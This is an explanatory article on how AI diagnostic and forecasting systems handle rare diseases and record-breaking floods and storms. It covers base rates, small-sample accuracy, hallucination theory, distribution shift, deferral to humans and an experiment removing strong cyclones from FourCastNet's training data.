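# How AI decision systems perform on rare diseases and in fast-moving emergencies, and when they should defer to human experts

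## Rare diseases, fast-moving emergencies and the AI systems used in them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help doctors diagnose disease and help officials forecast floods, map storm damage and handle emergency calls. Most of them learn from past cases, which works well when there are many past cases and new ones resemble them. Rare diseases provide few cases to learn from, and disasters and epidemics can be faster and more extreme than any on record. The usual advice for both settings is to pass doubtful cases to a human expert. This advice depends on the system being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and on someone better placed to decide being available in time.

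Kyra was nine when her mother noticed that her karate stances had become shallower. She was also slowing down at soccer, and she walked and ran on her toes. Her pediatrician could not find the cause and sent her to a specialist. By thirteen she used a wheelchair, depended on a ventilator and still had no diagnosis. She received one about a week before her 28th birthday, after researchers re-examined old unsolved cases with one of OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). She has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a genetic disorder in which abnormal protein structures collect in the muscle fibers.

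Before dawn on November 19, 2026, the St. Johns River near Cocoa, Florida, stood at 17.7 feet, breaking the record of 17.55 feet set in October 1953 (James, *Florida River Highest Level Ever Recorded as Extreme Rain Continues*). Water enters homes there at 17.2 feet, and the National Weather Service expected the river to reach 18 feet by the afternoon. Four days later, the river also broke its record above Lake Harney, reaching 13.11 feet, compared with 12.67 feet in 2022. By then the governor had declared a state of emergency in 23 counties (Commander, 2026, *Florida river breaks record as DeSantis seeks new disaster declaration*).

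Kyra's doctors had years to work but didn't know what was wrong. In Florida, the emergency was obvious, and the uncertainty was about how high the water would rise and who should leave. The county was telling people in low-lying areas not to wait for the water to reach their homes.

### Rare diseases in numbers

Under European law, a disease is rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people. The American law of 1983 defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, which at the time meant 86 in 100,000, according to *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019).

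Nobody knows exactly how many rare diseases there are. In *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap*, Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) report estimates from about 3,500 to more than 8,000. They regard the 7,952 entries in the European database Orphanet at the end of 2022 as the most reliable count. The World Health Assembly passed a resolution on rare diseases in 2025, and the Pan American Health Organization's summary of the meeting, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*, gives figures of more than 7,000 diseases and over 300 million people. The number of people is consistent with Nguengang Wakap and colleagues' estimate that 3.5 to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, live with a rare disease. They left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings and had usable data for only about two thirds of the remaining diseases, so they think the true share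 is probably higher.

Rare-disease patients are spread very unevenly across diseases. Of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analyzed, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million, so almost no doctor will ever see the typical rare disease. The 149 most common diseases in the analysis account for roughly four fifths of all patients. A diagnostic system could therefore do well for most patients but badly on most diseases, and a single average would show only one of these results.

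Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 patients or their close relatives in 41 European countries. The mean time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years, but the median was only nine months, because the quarter of patients who waited more than five years pulled the mean up. Patients took about five months on average to first see a doctor, and diagnosis then took another 4.3 years. Children and teenagers waited longest. When symptoms began between the ages of two and nine, as Kyra's did, the mean was 8.8 years. All the patients in the survey had been diagnosed, so it doesn't cover people who are still waiting.

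The list of diseases is also growing. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 260 to 280 new ones a year, taken from a review by the International Rare Diseases Research Consortium of research between 2010 and 2016. That figure may be a little out of date. Ardigò and colleagues repeat a similar number, about 260 genetic diseases a year, but when they dated each disease by its first publication, they found that discovery had slowed since 2000. Both findings can be true, because a newly found gene may lead researchers to separate one disease from a condition that doctors described decades ago. If the older rate still holds, a model whose training data ended two years ago has missed about 500 diseases.

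### The kinds of system

The older diagnostic tools work on a patient's phenotype, meaning their symptoms, signs and test findings. Someone first translates these into the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms for abnormal features. Some tools use only these terms. PubCaseFinder, for instance, looks for the published case reports that best match them. Exomiser also uses the patient's genetic variants. It filters out variants that are common in the population, estimates how harmful each remaining variant is, checks whether the inheritance pattern fits, and compares the patient's features with those already linked to each gene in people and animals. It then ranks the candidate genes.

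Large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in text, do not need the coding step because a doctor can give them the notes as written. From memory, they can offer only what their training text contained. LLM agents get around part of that limit by running searches and other programs. In DeepRare, an agent system built by Zhao and colleagues, a central LLM runs separate programs that extract phenotype terms, look up similar patients, search the medical literature and run Exomiser. It drafts a few hypotheses from the results and searches again for evidence that supports or refutes them. If it rejects them all, it repeats the cycle. The doctor gets a ranked list of diseases with references for each.

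Emergency systems are more varied. An AI weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and repeats the step on its own output to forecast further ahead. It has learned this step from decades of past weather, whereas a physics-based model solves the equations of the atmosphere. AI flood models learn how rain turns into river flow, often from many rivers at once, so data from other rivers can improve forecasts for a river with a short record. Damage-mapping systems compare satellite or aerial images from before and after a disaster and sort buildings by how badly they are damaged.

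Other systems deal with people one at a time. Hospital alert systems compute a risk score from data such as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and notify staff when the score passes a threshold. They often target sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Call-handling aids transcribe emergency calls as they happen and flag signs of conditions such as cardiac arrest. Chatbots answer the public's questions about symptoms, shelters and road closures. An LLM needs a live source for current road closures because its training data predates them.

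### Four troubles that go by one name

When AI decision systems fail on unusual cases, people often blame a lack of data. That phrase covers at least four separate problems, and solving one may not help with another.

The shortage of training examples is the most obvious of them. Kyra's disease had 60 published cases, according to the charity CureMFM13, as cited in ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). The charity's name suggests that it counted only her subtype, not the whole group of myopathies. Sixty is not unusually low. For 2,496 of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analyzed, Orphanet's prevalence data consisted of reports of single cases, 85,680 in all, or about 34 per disease. Ardigò and colleagues counted papers instead of patients, and found that half of the 5,257 non-cancer diseases in their main analysis had publications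 but no registered clinical trial and no drug in development. The median disease in that half had 54 papers.

A system may also have plenty of examples of the disease but poor information about the patient, a problem that more published cases would not fix. Zhao and colleagues warn that the hospital records they used mix self-reported symptoms with complications of surgery, and that many are incomplete. A fever from an infected wound, coded alongside the signs of an inherited disorder, can lead a phenotype tool to the wrong disease. Coding can also omit important information. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trace some errors to decisive details that were lost when notes were converted to HPO terms.

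Conditions can also differ from those in the past, as they did on the St. Johns River. A model trained only on readings from the gauge near Cocoa would have had decades of data, with no reading above 17.55 feet. The new record of 17.7 feet was less than two inches higher, so the model would not have had to extrapolate far. The difference can be much larger. Gerard (2026) reports in *Record “catastrophic” flooding impacting the Four Corners region* that in October 2026 the San Juan River at Farmington, New Mexico, crested feet above a record more than a century old. A difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. In one kind, concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different. For example, a fever and a dry cough pointed to other illnesses in early 2019 than they did in the spring of 2020. A disease that nobody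 had described when training ended is also a case of distribution shift.

Finally, conditions can change while somebody is still deciding. The Associated Press' *Weather conditions again brought devastating floods to a vulnerable swath of Texas* (2026) reports that in July 2026, long before sunrise, a shallow stretch of the Guadalupe River in Texas rose higher than a two-story house within five hours. An evacuation plan based on an hour-old reading may no longer fit the conditions. A flood can also break records without rising quickly. The St. Johns falls only about an inch per mile, so its levels can keep rising for days after a storm, and a record flood there still leaves time to think. On the Guadalupe, even a very good model would go wrong with stale inputs, and every handover to a human would use up minutes.

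This last problem usually doesn't arise with rare diseases, but it can. In the survey by Faye and colleagues, 45% of respondents reported a sudden onset of symptoms that needed urgent care. Such a patient can arrive in an emergency room with an incomplete medical record and a disease that has thirty published cases, and get worse while the staff wait for test results.

### Worse than what?

Whether a system appears to do worse on unusual cases can depend on what it is compared with. The usual measure for diagnosis is top-k accuracy (also called Recall@k or Hit@k), the share of cases in which the right answer is among the system's first k suggestions. Chen and colleagues use k = 5 as their main measure, arguing that five suggestions leave room for plausible alternatives and are few enough for a busy doctor to read. A system's top-5 accuracy is always at least as high as its top-1 accuracy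 on the same cases, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

In a hypothetical example, a system has a top-5 accuracy of 85% on common diseases and 50% on rare ones. On the same rare cases, an older phenotype tool reaches 40%, a family doctor 25% and a specialist clinic 60%.

| What the system's 50% on rare cases is set against | Difference |
|---|---|
| The same system on ordinary cases (85%) | 35 points worse |
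| An older tool on the same rare cases (40%) | 10 points better |
| A family doctor on the same rare cases (25%) | 25 points better |
| A specialist clinic on the same rare cases (60%) | 10 points worse |

All four rows are true, but they are useful for different purposes. An engineer looking for a system's weaknesses needs to compare its performance on rare and ordinary cases. That comparison can mislead, because rare cases may be harder for everybody. If the family doctor's accuracy is 80% on common diseases, it falls by 55 points on rare ones, while the system's falls by 35. A hospital choosing between products needs to compare the system with another method, just as a weather service would compare an AI forecast with a physics-based one for the same storm.

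For a patient, the relevant comparison is between the AI system and the person who would otherwise decide, who is seldom the best specialist in the country. In the survey by Faye and colleagues, 73% of respondents said that they or their relative had been misdiagnosed at least once, though the term included cases where doctors ignored the symptoms or attributed them to psychological causes. In a flood, the comparison is with whoever is on duty, perhaps in the middle of the night, using the information and time available to them.

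Deferral means that a system hands a case to a human instead of deciding it. Choosing which cases to defer requires a signal of when the system is likely to be wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't provide. The property to look for is calibration, or how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives diagnoses 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. A system can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it gets three cases in ten right and gives each case 30% confidence, it is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three correct answers. Deferral is worthwhile only when the human's answer is likely to be better than the system's, taking the effects of the delay into account.

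## Why scarce data and changing conditions cause errors

Even a system that has learned all it can about a rare disease will raise many false alarms, because people without the disease vastly outnumber people with it. In a hypothetical example, a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, and a health service runs a screening program on the records of a million. The program flags 95% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the people who don't (its specificity). It therefore flags 95 of the 100 people with the disease and 9,999 of the 999,900 without it, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

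By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged person has the disease equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the rate at which the program flags people with the disease divided by the rate at which it flags people without it. In this example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, the ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95, and the odds end at 95 to 9,999. For half of the alarms to be right, the ratio would have to be 9,999, which would require a specificity above 99.99% at the same sensitivity. A higher base rate helps, but most alarms can still be wrong. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* uses the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity. Only about 9% of that test's positive results would be right.

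Some real tools have a specificity above 99.99%. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested MendelScan, which searches British primary-care records for signs of rare diseases. Its 42 algorithms are hand-built rules and scores, not trained models, but base rates affect both in the same way. The researchers, who included staff of the company that makes the tool, ran the algorithms on nearly 40,000 patients with one of 34 rare diseases and on two million other patients. The median specificity was 99.9966%, or about one false alarm for every 29,000 people without the disease. But when the researchers adjusted for how common each disease is, they found that a median of only 3.1% of flags would be correct. The algorithms also miss most patients with the diseases, with a median sensitivity of 3.8%.

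A tool can be useful even if 97% of its flags are wrong. The median MendelScan algorithm flags about four people in 100,000, so doctors would have few records to check. In *An artificial intelligence-based approach for identifying rare disease patients*, an AI search for Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder, flagged 104 of 350,116 patients. General practitioners reviewed the records and kept 22, and specialists classed five as definite cases. The flags were few enough to review, but far too unreliable to justify treating all 104 patients for Pompe disease.

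Base rates also affect systems that rank possible diagnoses. Suppose a pattern of symptoms occurs in 90% of patients with a rare disease but only 1% of patients with a common one. If the rare disease affects 1 in 10,000 people and the common one 1 in 100, then among a million people, 90 have the pattern and the rare disease, and 100 have the pattern and the common one. The best single guess for all 190 is the common disease. A system that always makes this guess is as accurate as possible, but it misses every patient with the rare disease. More training cases wouldn't change the guess, but more information about the patient, such as a genetic test, might. A system that suggests five diagnoses can include both diseases.

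### Too few patients for a reliable test

It is also hard to measure a system's accuracy on any one rare disease. Suppose, in another invented case, that a system correctly diagnoses four out of five patients. Its observed accuracy is 80%, but the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The ends are set so that a system with a true accuracy of 28% would get four or more patients right only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy just over 99% would get four or fewer right about 2.5% of the time.

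The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed accuracy. For four correct answers out of five, it gives a range of 45% to 115%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For five out of five, it gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the formula on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, where the true accuracy was known. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They consider the exact interval too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, which runs from about 38% to 96% for four out of five. This is somewhat narrower than the exact interval, but still consistent with a system that is usually wrong or one that is almost never wrong.

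Small samples also make the accuracy of laboratory tests uncertain. *Analytical Performance of the EasyPGX Ready NTRK Fusion Assay* describes a test for certain gene fusions in tumors. The test detected every sample of eight fusion types, so its measured sensitivity for each was 100%. But for types with only one sample, the exact 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5% to 100%.

For a system that is right 80% of the time, it takes about 60 patients to narrow the confidence interval for its accuracy to ten points either way. That would use up every published case of Kyra's disease, and if the system was trained on those cases, the test will partly measure memorization. Researchers usually deal with the shortage by pooling patients with many diseases. The pooled accuracy estimate can be precise, but it doesn't tell a doctor how far to trust the system on one particular disease.

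### Diseases that are missing from the data

Pooling can't help with diseases that no patient in the data has. The Good-Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the share of future patients who will have one of these diseases. It divides the number of diseases that appear exactly once in the data by the number of patients.

Suppose a registry holds 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are the only one with their disease. If we remove one patient at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 has the same disease. A new patient from the same population is in nearly the same position as the removed patient, so about 20% of future patients will have a disease that is not in the registry. This estimate may be badly off if the new patient comes from a different population, for example if the registry is in Spain and the patient is in Japan.

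Collecting more data does not necessarily eliminate rare cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that in many collections with a few common categories and many uncommon ones, the share of categories that appear only once stays roughly constant as the data grow. A large enough registry would include most of the thousands of rare diseases, but covering every combination of disease, genetic variant and age of onset would be much harder.

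*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models scarce data by treating each category as a mixture of subgroups, some with a single training example and others with none. One representative example can noticeably improve a system's accuracy on the subgroup it represents, but the system may have to memorize the example's label because it can't infer it from the rest of the data. If the label is wrong, the system memorizes the mistake, which is a real risk for diseases that doctors often misdiagnose.

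### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala used the Good-Turing estimate to explain why LLMs hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Their argument concerns base models, which are LLMs trained to predict text, with no further training to make them helpful or careful. It also concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, which nobody could infer from other facts.

Suppose that a fifth of the true statements of some kind are ones that the model has never seen. If the model is calibrated, in the sense that it produces kinds of statement about as often as they occur in real text, about a fifth of its own output must also consist of statements that it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the truths. So nearly all of that fifth will be false. Since the model's makers can't observe the unseen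 statements directly, the proof estimates their share from the facts that appear once. With a probability of at least 99%, under some assumptions about how evenly the probability is spread over unseen facts:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact of this kind. Miscalibration is how far the model departs from the frequencies in real text. The next term is tiny when there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and the last one allows for chance in the training sample. As an invented example, suppose n is a million, the share of facts seen once is 20%, miscalibration is 2 points, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms are then 0.03 and 0.7 points, so the model must hallucinate in at least 17% of its statements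 of this kind. With only a thousand documents, the last term alone would be 22 points, and the formula would not guarantee any minimum hallucination rate. The result is informative about LLMs trained on huge collections of text, but not about a small model trained on a hospital registry.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It compared producing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. A base model can serve as a judge by accepting the answers to which it assigns a high enough probability. Its error rate in producing answers is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, so whatever makes valid answers hard to recognize also makes them hard to produce. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get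 at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday causes few errors because it appears many times. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps this distinction between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, and recurring patterns such as grammar, which don't.

Hallucinations are unavoidable only in base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They attribute the persistence of hallucinations in finished models partly to how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose stating a confidence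 threshold in the question and penalizing errors to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and the same guess would lose six points on average. Tuning a diagnostic system on ordinary accuracy tests therefore does little to train it to say when it doesn't recognize a disease.

More training data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that gives some probability to statements outside that data, whether or not the model is calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026) showed this in *Innovation*, using the term "innovation" for how much probability a model gives to such statements. One of Kalai and Vempala's results, which rests on fewer assumptions, gets weaker as the training data grow, so it had seemed possible that more data would solve the problem. A model that only repeated its training data could avoid the problem, but it would be of little use for a patient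 whose combination of symptoms is new.

The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for much of medicine. If a gene builds part of the muscle fiber, a harmful variant in it is more likely to cause weakness than deafness, even if nobody has written about that variant. Even neglected rare diseases often have dozens of papers about them, so facts that appear only once are more likely to be details, such as the effect of a single variant in one family. An LLM could therefore name a rare disease correctly and then invent details about it.

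Another remedy is to make a model more confident in what it has learned well. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations after deliberately making a model less calibrated in this way. For rare diseases, this could increase errors, because the extra probability for familiar answers comes from unfamiliar ones.

### When new cases differ from old ones

The results so far are based on the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is often false in a disaster or an epidemic. Whether a system can still perform well depends heavily on what has changed.

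Sometimes only the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a flood model was trained on storms with up to 150 millimeters of rain, and a new storm brings 300 (both figures are invented). Water may still run off the land by the same rules, but the training data include no examples of runoff from that much rain.

In other cases, the base rate changes. If the invented screening program from the start moved to a specialist clinic where 1 in 100 patients has the disease, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones among 10,000 patients. About 49% of its alarms would be right, instead of under 1%, even though the program and the disease are the same. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, differences in prevalence are easy to correct for, at least in simple models. If a model trained at a base rate of 1% gives a patient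 a 50% chance of having the disease, and the base rate is now 10%, the odds before any evidence have risen elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. The patient's odds rise by the same factor, from 1:1 to 11:1, or a probability of about 92%. This correction doesn't work for a model whose training data didn't include the disease, because its odds for that disease start at zero and stay at zero when multiplied.

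Concept drift, a change in what the inputs mean, is usually the hardest kind of drift to deal with. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when models that predicted how many patients a hospital would hold went wrong. People with milder illness stayed away and complications of COVID-19 brought in more high-risk patients, so an admission no longer meant the same thing as in the training data.

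Real events often combine all of these changes. A new virus changes who comes to the hospital and how common each disease is, and therefore what a cough is likely to indicate. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* advises against assuming that the link between inputs and outcomes stays fixed when the inputs change, because an unmeasured factor may be affecting both.

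Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much damage such changes can do. It applies to a system that sorts cases into two classes:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½ × divergence + λ

An ordinary test measures the error on old cases. Half the divergence is the largest change, from old cases to new ones, in how often any two rules the system could have learned disagree. If two rules agree on nearly all the old cases but disagree on many new ones, the old data can't show which to use. This term depends only on the inputs, so estimating it doesn't require the right answers for the new cases. With few cases, the estimate is uncertain, and the full formula has a further term for that. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on old and new cases. If no rule works in both settings,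 λ is large and training on old cases is unreliable.

In a hypothetical example, the error on old cases is 8%, half the divergence is 12 percentage points and λ is 5 points, so the error on new cases is at most 25%. The actual error could be 8% or lower, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

Concept drift mainly increases λ. Suppose 30% of patients have a certain pattern of symptoms both before and after a change, but the pattern always meant disease A before and always means disease B afterwards. The inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero. Yet any fixed rule must be wrong about these patients either before or after the change, so λ is at least 30 percentage points. A hospital that monitored only symptoms would not notice the change until confirmed diagnoses came back.

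### How fast change makes data scarce

Once some new cases do have confirmed outcomes, a system can learn from them, and the question becomes how many older cases to use alongside them. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, build on a line of work on this trade-off that began in the 1990s. A small sample of recent cases is noisy, while a large one reaches back to a time when conditions were different. In simplified form, a system that learns from the latest n cases has an error of about

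c/√n + dn

where c reflects how much the system has to learn from examples and d is how much conditions change from one case to the next. Adding one more old case reduces the first term by roughly c/(2n√n) and increases the second by d. The error is lowest when these are equal, at n = (c/2d)^(2/3).

The table uses invented values, with c = 1 and two speeds of change.

| Most recent cases used | Error with slow change (d = 0.0005) | Error with fast change (d = 0.004) |
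|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

When conditions change eight times faster, the best number of cases falls from 100 to 25, and the lowest achievable error doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. An archive of 200 cases that is nearly ideal under slow change becomes almost useless under fast change. So a system can be short of data in an emergency even when its operators have decades of records. The lowest error grows with the cube root of the rate of change, d, and no learning method can do better in the worst case.

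In this formula, d is the speed of change per case, not per hour. If conditions change at the same pace but confirmed cases arrive eight times faster, d falls to an eighth and the lowest error halves. A large epidemic with quick laboratory tests may therefore be easier to learn from than a flash flood. During the five-hour rise on the Guadalupe, a gauge that reported every 15 minutes would have produced 20 readings. These would provide less information than 20 independent cases, which the formula assumes, because each river level depends heavily on the one before.

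In practice nobody knows d in advance, but Mazzetto and Upfal's method needs no estimate of how fast conditions are changing. It starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the number of cases it uses. At each step, it compares the current batch with one twice as large, and it stops when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Its error is within a constant factor of the error from using the best possible number of cases. But even that number can leave a large error, as in the right-hand column of the table.

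Many systems rely on drift detectors, which compare a recent stretch of data with an older one and raise an alarm if they differ. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) stresses that the result depends on the stretch chosen, and most detectors leave the user to set its length. Detectors that track a system's error rate also need confirmed outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Even after an alarm, users must decide when to retrain, because detectors don't indicate how much new data is enough. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) tries to address this problem. For example, if a model trained on n cases has an error of 1/√n, retraining on the first nine cases after a sudden change would still leave an error of 0.33.

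### What can stand in for examples

All these formulas leave out how much a system knows before it sees any examples of the problem at hand. In the trade-off above, prior knowledge reduces c because the system has less to learn from examples. If it cut c to an eighth in the fast-changing case, the lowest error would fall from 0.30 to 0.075, and the system would need only about six recent cases to reach it.

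Such knowledge can come from several sources. A flood model can learn from other rivers, and a diagnostic system from diseases that affect the same genes or organs. Alsentzer, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases* that their system, SHEPHERD, can suggest the correct diagnosis even for patients with novel genetic diseases. LLMs can draw on textbooks and case reports, and an agent that searches the literature can find a paper from last month. Kalai and Vempala see a statistical case for consulting a database of facts even if all of them were in the training data, since a model may not retain every fact it has read. Physics-based weather models start from equations that hold in record storms as well as ordinary ones.

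Each of these can also fail. Another river may have steeper banks, so learning from it introduces another kind of distribution shift. A literature search can't find a disease that nobody has described, and physical equations give limited help if the input readings are poor. There is also no formula for how much c shrinks when a model has read a million medical papers, so researchers have to measure it. One way is to remove the rare cases from a system's training data and see how much worse it gets, as one team did with strong tropical cyclones.

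## Experiments that add or remove rare cases in training

Researchers can train the same system twice, with and without rare cases, and test both versions on the same new rare cases. If nothing else differs, the missing training cases must have caused any gap in accuracy. This comparison can show whether a system does badly on rare cases because it had too few examples or because those cases are harder for everybody, which tests of a finished system can't.

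### Taking strong cyclones out of the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran this experiment on FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the records contain no example of it. Sun and colleagues explain in *SIAM News* that such experiments are uncommon because training is expensive and developers usually spend their computing time on improving forecasts. FourCastNet was a practical choice because it is much cheaper to train than newer models.

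The team trained FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at sea level, so for one training set the team deleted every snapshot of the atmosphere in which that pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories, and left the weaker ones in.

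Deleting the strong cyclones removed a quarter of the data, which could by itself make the forecasts worse. As a control, the team made another set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random, while keeping every strong cyclone and the same balance of seasons. In two further sets, they deleted strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. They trained five models on each of the five sets, each from different random starting values, for 25 models in all. Training each model took about a week on four specialized processors.

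The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The team counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which only roughly matches the official category.

| What the team deleted | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with all the data |
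| Strong cyclones everywhere | Storms stall or weaken, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Storms there strengthen, but less than with all the data |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Storms there strengthen, but less than with all the data |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miph in 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. For each training set, the team ran five models from 51 slightly different starting conditions, producing 255 forecasts of Lee. The models trained with strong cyclones predicted the rapid strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa. The models trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, and their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

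The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones had some success on the first day. As the forecast storm approached the limit of their training data, its growth slowed sharply. When a forecast started a day after the storm had passed that limit, the models weakened it back toward values found in that data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

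Since the random control did about as well as the full training set, the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure.

### Why nobody would have noticed

The models trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather as well as the others, both globally and in the tropics. They also did as well on Category 1 and 2 storms, and about as well on the paths of Category 5 storms, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that aren't rare. A weather service comparing the models on any of these measures would have had no reason to prefer one. The divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' formula measures this kind of risk.

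Nothing in the forecasts themselves showed that they were wrong either. They predicted a plausible Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming. Forecasters often judge how certain a forecast is by running it many times and seeing how much the results differ, but all 255 forecasts of Lee predicted that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa. A rule that passed uncertain forecasts to a human expert might well have missed this one. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for early signs that a model is failing, but they found none in their experiment.

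Sun and colleagues checked whether the models' cyclones obeyed a known physical balance. In a real cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the force pushing air toward the low-pressure center nearly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the circling wind. The FourCastNet models trained without the strong storms violated this balance within about 200 kilometers of the center. But the models trained on all the data violated it about as badly, and they still forecast the strong storms fairly well. So the violation doesn't explain the difference in their forecasts, and forcing a model to respect the balance might not help with unseen storms.

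### Help from another ocean

The models trained without strong cyclones from just one basin did much better in that basin than the models trained without any strong cyclones. They predicted that every storm tested would strengthen, and for many storms they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, their results for three of the 13 storms were similar to those of models trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found these results surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a model could have learned that very strong storms occur only in certain places.

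The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, below 988 hPa, but these did not help the models. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones are driven by the heat that condensing water releases. Lower pressure also goes with stronger wind in the tropics, but farther north a very low pressure can occur with light winds. Apparently, the models could learn from storms in another ocean that worked the same way, but similar pressure alone was not enough.

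So an event that breaks a local record may not be new to a model trained on global data. Sun and colleagues mention similar results for extreme rain in other AI models, which could forecast events that were new to one region but common in another. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) raises the same possibility about newer models that still forecast well when temperatures pass local heat and cold records. For flood forecasting, training on rivers that flood for the same reasons as the target river should therefore help more than training on rivers that happen to have reached the same height.

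The experiment used one model, first released in 2022, and one type of extreme weather, which limits how far its results can be generalized. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. They also allow that models might learn some other extremes from weaker examples. The experiment also tested a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, while many real events break records by a small margin.

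Scher and Messori got a similar result from a much simpler experiment in 2019, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). They trained a neural network on Lorenz-63, a small set of equations with chaotic behavior. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very poorly on any part they removed from the training data.

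### Adding invented patients

For rare diseases, Chen and colleagues added cases to the training data instead of removing them. Their system, RaDaR (Rare Disease navigatoR), is an open LLM that reads a doctor's notes and suggests diagnoses. It has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is small enough for many hospitals to run on their own computers, so patient records don't have to leave the hospital.

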